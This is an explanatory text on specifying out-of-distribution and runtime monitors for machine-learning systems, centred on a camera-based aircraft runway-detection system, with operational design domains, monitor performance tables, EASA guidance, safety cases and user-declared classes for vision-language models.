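Broad detection also divides the allowed false alarms among the categories. Suppose a system has five independent checks, one for each type of shift. Each check's score follows a standard normal distribution on ordinary images and rises by three standard deviations on its own type of shift. A single check with a false-alarm rate of 5% would detect 91% of its target images. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the five checks can wrongly reject only about 1% of ordinary images, and the system then detects about 76% of each type. Using all five checks therefore lowers detection by 15 percentage points for a deployer who expects only one type of shift. For a deployer who could face any of the five, it gives 76% detection of each type, whereas a single check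 would detect 91% of one type and 5% of the other four.

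## How is the purpose written down for a real deployment?

Engineers who build automated cars and aircraft usually begin with a list of the conditions under which the system should work, called the *operational design domain* (ODD). The list may cover weather, location, time of day and the state of the vehicle. It determines much of what a detector should reject, because the developers never committed to making the system work outside those conditions.

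*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 study by Mathieu Dario and colleagues, applies the idea to a camera system that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing. A small network draws a box around the runway in each image, and a later step can use the runway's position in the image to calculate where the aircraft is.

### The conditions for a landing

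Dario and colleagues wrote the ODD as four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline.
- The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

The landing cone consists of six ranges:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
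| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

A computer can check these numbers, but not a phrase like "a normal approach". An aircraft with a roll of 12° is outside the ODD even if the picture is sharp and the network finds the runway.

Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public collection of runway pictures, were inside the cone, so Dario and colleagues removed the rest. A detector trained on the whole collection would have learned to treat thousands of disallowed approaches as normal.

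### Three reasons to reject an image

Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threat:

- An *ODD violation* breaks the written conditions, as when the aircraft approaches too steeply.
- An *OOD input* satisfies the conditions but differs from the training images.
- An *ID error* resembles the training images, but the network still gets it wrong. They put adversarial images in this group.

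This makes "OOD" narrower than usual, since it leaves out everything beyond the ODD. They also restrict an OOD monitor to the image and readings from other sensors, not the network's internal activity. If an alarm depends on internal activity, nobody can tell whether the image was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one. Under this rule, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis are monitors of the model's scope (the set of inputs it handles correctly), not OOD detectors.

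The experiment used one simple monitor for each threat, in this order:

| Monitor | What it uses | When it rejects an image |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The aircraft's position and attitude | Any of the six values is outside the cone |
| OOD | The image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges | Any of the four is extreme compared with the training images |
| Model scope | The network's logits | They fall outside boxes drawn around the logits of correct detections |

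The fourth condition excludes fog, so a foggy image is an ODD violation. But LARD has no weather records, so the ODD monitor checks only the cone, and Dario and colleagues used fog to test the OOD monitor. An aircraft with a visibility sensor could check for fog directly. Which monitor can detect fog therefore depends on the sensors on board.

### What the monitors caught and what they cost

Dario and colleagues measured three shares of all $n$ test images:

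$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}, \quad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \quad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}$$

The network counts as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match the correct one. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least 70% of the total area they cover.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

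| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the network got right. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%, and the ODD and OOD monitors hardly improved on that. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors only because it rejected more images.

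Counting errors undervalues the ODD monitor because it has another job, which is to keep the system within the conditions its developers tested. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who expected the monitor to find the network's mistakes.

Whether the monitors are worth having depends on the costs. Suppose that rejecting an image costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong one costs $c$. The average cost per image is then

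$$c \times \text{residual hazard} + \text{safety gain} + \text{availability cost}$$

| Choice | $c = 2$ | $c = 4$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.40 | 0.81 | 2.02 |
| Model scope only | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| ODD and model scope | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
| All three | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| Reject every image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once $c$ exceeds about 5.7, the best choice is to reject every image, which amounts to switching the system off. For a wrong runway position during a landing, $c$ is probably far higher. Some of the test images were outside the ODD, and a real system would combine many images in a row, so its error rate could be lower. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

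They also damaged the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. Since the position data stayed the same, the ODD monitor could not have noticed. Four of the fifteen results show how differently the other two behaved:

| Damage | Network's error rate | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct images rejected by OOD monitor | Errors caught by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | almost 100% | 12% |
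| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

In heavy fog, the OOD monitor rejected 94% of the images that the network got right. These rejections count as false alarms in the availability cost, but all of them are correct under the written ODD. A developer therefore has to decide whether the metric or the ODD takes precedence before reading the table.

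Frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor hardly reacted, probably because the monitor's four measurements stayed within their usual ranges. The model-scope monitor was the most selective on ordinary images but missed 94% of the errors under heavy noise. Dario and colleagues suggest that a monitor tied to the network is sensitive to whatever disturbs the network.

### Is the runway in the picture?

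In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that checks whether the network has found the features it needs. They call an image "out of model scope" if those features are missing. Dario and colleagues use nearly the same term for inputs the model gets wrong, so a specification that uses the term has to define it.

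Their network marks the four corners of a runway. Small errors matter because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres.

To build the monitor, they first broke the network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, with at most eight active for any patch of an image. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Patterns that were active about equally often in all four sources counted as *content*, and the others as *style*. Content patterns responded to things like runway edges and threshold markings, and style patterns to the textures of a particular simulator or map.

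The monitor then estimates the probability that an image is in scope:

$$\hat p(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j\, a_j(x)\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\; \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is 1 if pattern $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The monitor tends to reject an input with no active patterns, and each active pattern can only make acceptance more likely. An engineer can easily explain an alarm by listing the expected patterns that were missing.

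The monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns. About 78% of the chosen patterns were content patterns, compared with 50% for a random choice.

To create images that the monitor should reject, Valentin and colleagues cut windows from the same landing pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside. This removes the differences between datasets that make many OOD tests too easy. But it tests whether the runway is in the window, not whether the network has marked it correctly. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but a minority of images, many with badly obscured runways, had very large errors that raised the average to 4.4. Those images belong to the set that the monitor should accept, so the test counts accepting them as correct even though the network's answers are badly wrong.

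The division into content and style is also limited by the four sources. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four show clear skies, a pattern for clear sky would count as content. In their experiment, the share of a network's reliance that fell on content patterns also did not explain accuracy. It was 82% for this network and 80% for one trained from scratch, whose median error was much larger, at 3.2 pixels.

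### What the aviation regulator asks for

Both landing studies refer to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper separates the *operational domain* of a whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning part. In one example, Daedalean's visual landing system, the operational domain includes altitude, glide slope, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds properties of the camera image, such as brightness and contrast.

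Someone has to translate one list into the other, for instance by working out how dark an image can get under the permitted weather. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA's framework offers limited guidance on this step.

EASA expects developers to build in the means to monitor three things:

- whether the inputs stay within the ODD, in both their range and their distribution
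- whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- whether the system's confidence in its outputs stays at the specified level

The system's records should include the results. Range and distribution are separate requirements because every input can be within range while the distribution is wrong. If developers expected one landing in ten to face a low sun but eight in ten do, each image is still within range, but the measured error rate may no longer apply. EASA gives this kind of drift as an example of what developers should look for in recorded data.

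EASA anticipates other responses besides rejection. When an input is outside the ODD, EASA suggests functions that let the machine-learning part continue to behave as intended. When the input is outside the operational domain, the system can't do its job at all, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the flight safe. If an image is too dark for the network but the aircraft is still flying in permitted conditions, the system might therefore need another source of guidance.

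Checking the limits can be easy for simple sensor readings. For images, EASA mentions an OOD detector as one possible technique and leaves the developer to define suitable performance metrics. EASA does not present the concept paper as definitive guidance. At first, it will accept machine learning only in components below the two highest levels of criticality.

EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

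### From an alarm to an action

Safety engineers have to argue in writing that a system is acceptably safe. The argument and its evidence form a *safety case*, which developers must keep up to date for as long as the system operates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews detection methods from this point of view.

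A safety case holds only under the conditions it assumes. A network may work well in fog, but if the safety case assumes clear weather, nobody has shown that it is safe to rely on the network there. That is a reason to reject a foggy image even if the network gets it right. Hodge and colleagues also criticize researchers who treat "OOD" as another word for "unsafe".

They illustrate the possible causes of failure with a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The model may not have learned a third sign because of how developers trained it. In all three cases the car might at first respond the same way, such as by slowing down and alerting the driver. For a lasting remedy, developers could restrict where the car is sold in the first case, collect more pictures of the rare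 sign in the second, or change the training procedure in the third.

The immediate action also has to be possible. A specification can name any of the usual ones, but each relies on something outside the detector:

| Action | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hand over to a person | Somebody is paying attention and has time to respond |
| Stop or use a fallback | The fallback is safer than continuing |
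| Discard the output | The system can manage without it for a while |
| Retrain | The problem can wait, because retraining doesn't help with the input that caused the alarm |

A detector that checks inputs one at a time can miss slow changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot's detector should detect immediately, with plants that grow gradually around an agricultural robot. As the plants grow, every image might pass the threshold while the average moves away from the training data, so the system also needs to compare batches of inputs over time. If the shift leads to retraining, developers may have to replace both the model and its detector, then revise the ODD and the safety case.

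Hodge and colleagues recommend stating requirements as numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The numbers mean little unless the specification also names the inputs they apply to. In the runway experiment, for example, the same monitor caught every error under light noise but only 16% of the errors under frosted blur.

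### When the user declares what is in-distribution

Developers of the landing system chose their training images and could compare them with the ODD. Users of large vision-language models, which train on pictures and text from the web, usually can't make this comparison. Lin, Bai and colleagues note in *OODBench* (2026) that most such models are closed or released with only their parameters, so outsiders have no direct access to the training distribution. These models also have no fixed list of classes, so it is practically impossible to find classes that are certainly new to them.

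A user can still declare which classes to accept. Detectors such as NegLabel compare an image with the declared names and with a set of other words. In simplified form, the score for accepting an image is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k \in D} e^{\text{sim}(x,k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in D \cup N} e^{\text{sim}(x,k)/\tau}}$$

Here $D$ is the declared list, $N$ is the set of other words, $\text{sim}(x,k)$ measures how well image $x$ matches word $k$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The score is the declared list's share of the total match.

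In an invented example, a model matches a photograph of a cat 72% to "cat", 22% to "dog", 4% to "vehicle" and 2% to "tree". For a user who has declared only "dog" and "vehicle", the score is 0.26, and the detector would reject the photograph at a threshold of 0.5. For a user who has also declared "cat", the same model and photograph give a score of 0.98.

Training the model on cats helps a user who wants cats rejected, because the model can then label a cat as "cat" instead of "dog".

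A list of names doesn't fully define the purpose. "Dog" doesn't specify whether drawings, generated pictures or badly blurred photographs count, so the user has to declare those separately. A name like "crane" can match both a bird and a machine. An animal that nobody has described has no name in $N$, so its best match may well be a name on the declared list.

The declaration can also list permitted tasks. For example, a delivery company might permit a model only to read address labels and count parcels. A request to diagnose a rash from a photograph would then fall outside the declaration, even if the model could answer it well.

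Lin and colleagues take a different approach and define OOD by how weakly an image supports a word. Their measure is the pointwise mutual information between image $x$ and description $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

It is high when the image and the description occur together much more often than by chance. Under their definition, an object is OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. A half-hidden traffic light at the edge of a beach photograph could be OOD, even though traffic lights are common.

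Since nobody can compute these probabilities directly, they used scores from several models that match images with text. They labeled a pair of an image and an object name "hard" if all the models flagged it, and "simple" if the models disagreed. People then checked the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard, and the ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on these than on ordinary cases.

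Part of that drop arises because the benchmark was built from pairs that image-text matching models matched poorly, and the tested models may share those models' weaknesses. The benchmark is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on a declared list, because a model can overlook a traffic light even when "traffic light" is on the list. The user therefore needs an error rate measured on their own images as well as a check that the image belongs to a declared class.

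### A specification for the runway system

The table fills in a specification for a landing system that only displays guidance to the pilot of a light aircraft, as in EASA's example. Entries marked "assumed" are illustrative and do not come from EASA or the landing studies.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What to reject | Approaches outside the landing cone, fog, rain, darkness, hidden runways, and images in which the box doesn't match the runway | The ODD and error definition of Dario and colleagues |
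| Who acts on an alarm | The system hides its guidance and alerts the pilot, who continues by eye or aborts the landing | EASA's example includes functions for disabling the output and signalling an aborted landing; the rest is assumed |
| Costs | Showing a wrong position costs 100 times as much as hiding correct guidance | Assumed |
| Expected frequency | One approach in 200 needs an alert | Assumed |
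| Attacker | Nobody alters the camera images, but false satellite-navigation signals are possible | Assumed |
| Test data | Recordings of complete approaches to runways not used in training, including real video and bad weather, with separate sets for choosing the threshold and for the final test | Dario and colleagues kept runways separate; the rest is assumed |
| Threshold | Alerts on 99% of the approaches that need one and on at most 1% of the others | Assumed |

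With these costs, the system should hide its guidance under the cost rule for rejection whenever the chance of a wrong position exceeds 1%. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, the error rate among accepted images was still 17.7% with all three monitors running. Combining images over time might remove some errors, but the network would need to improve a great deal before the choice of threshold became the main problem.

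The specification's limit applies to alerts per approach, whereas the experiment counted images. At an assumed speed of 70 knots, an aircraft takes about 150 seconds to cross the landing cone, and a camera taking 10 images a second would produce 1,500 images in that time. The model-scope monitor, which had the lowest availability cost, would needlessly reject about 100 of them. If every rejection triggered an alert and rejections were independent, the false-alarm rate per image would have to be below about 7 in a million to meet the limit of one needless alert in 100 approaches.

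The system could instead alert the pilot only after, say, ten rejections in a row. This would ignore isolated mistakes but delay the alert by one second. However, consecutive images look alike, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one will often reject the next. Developers therefore can't calculate the alert rate from single images, so the test data have to include complete approaches.

The entry on attackers concerns the ODD monitor more than the camera. That monitor would get the aircraft's position from a sensor such as a satellite-navigation receiver. An attacker could send false signals that make the aircraft appear to be outside the cone, and the system would hide its guidance even though every image was normal. Comparing the position with a second, independent sensor would make this attack harder.

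Because so few approaches need an alert, only about a third of alerts would be correct even if the system met the threshold exactly. Developers would therefore also have to test whether pilots keep responding to the alerts.
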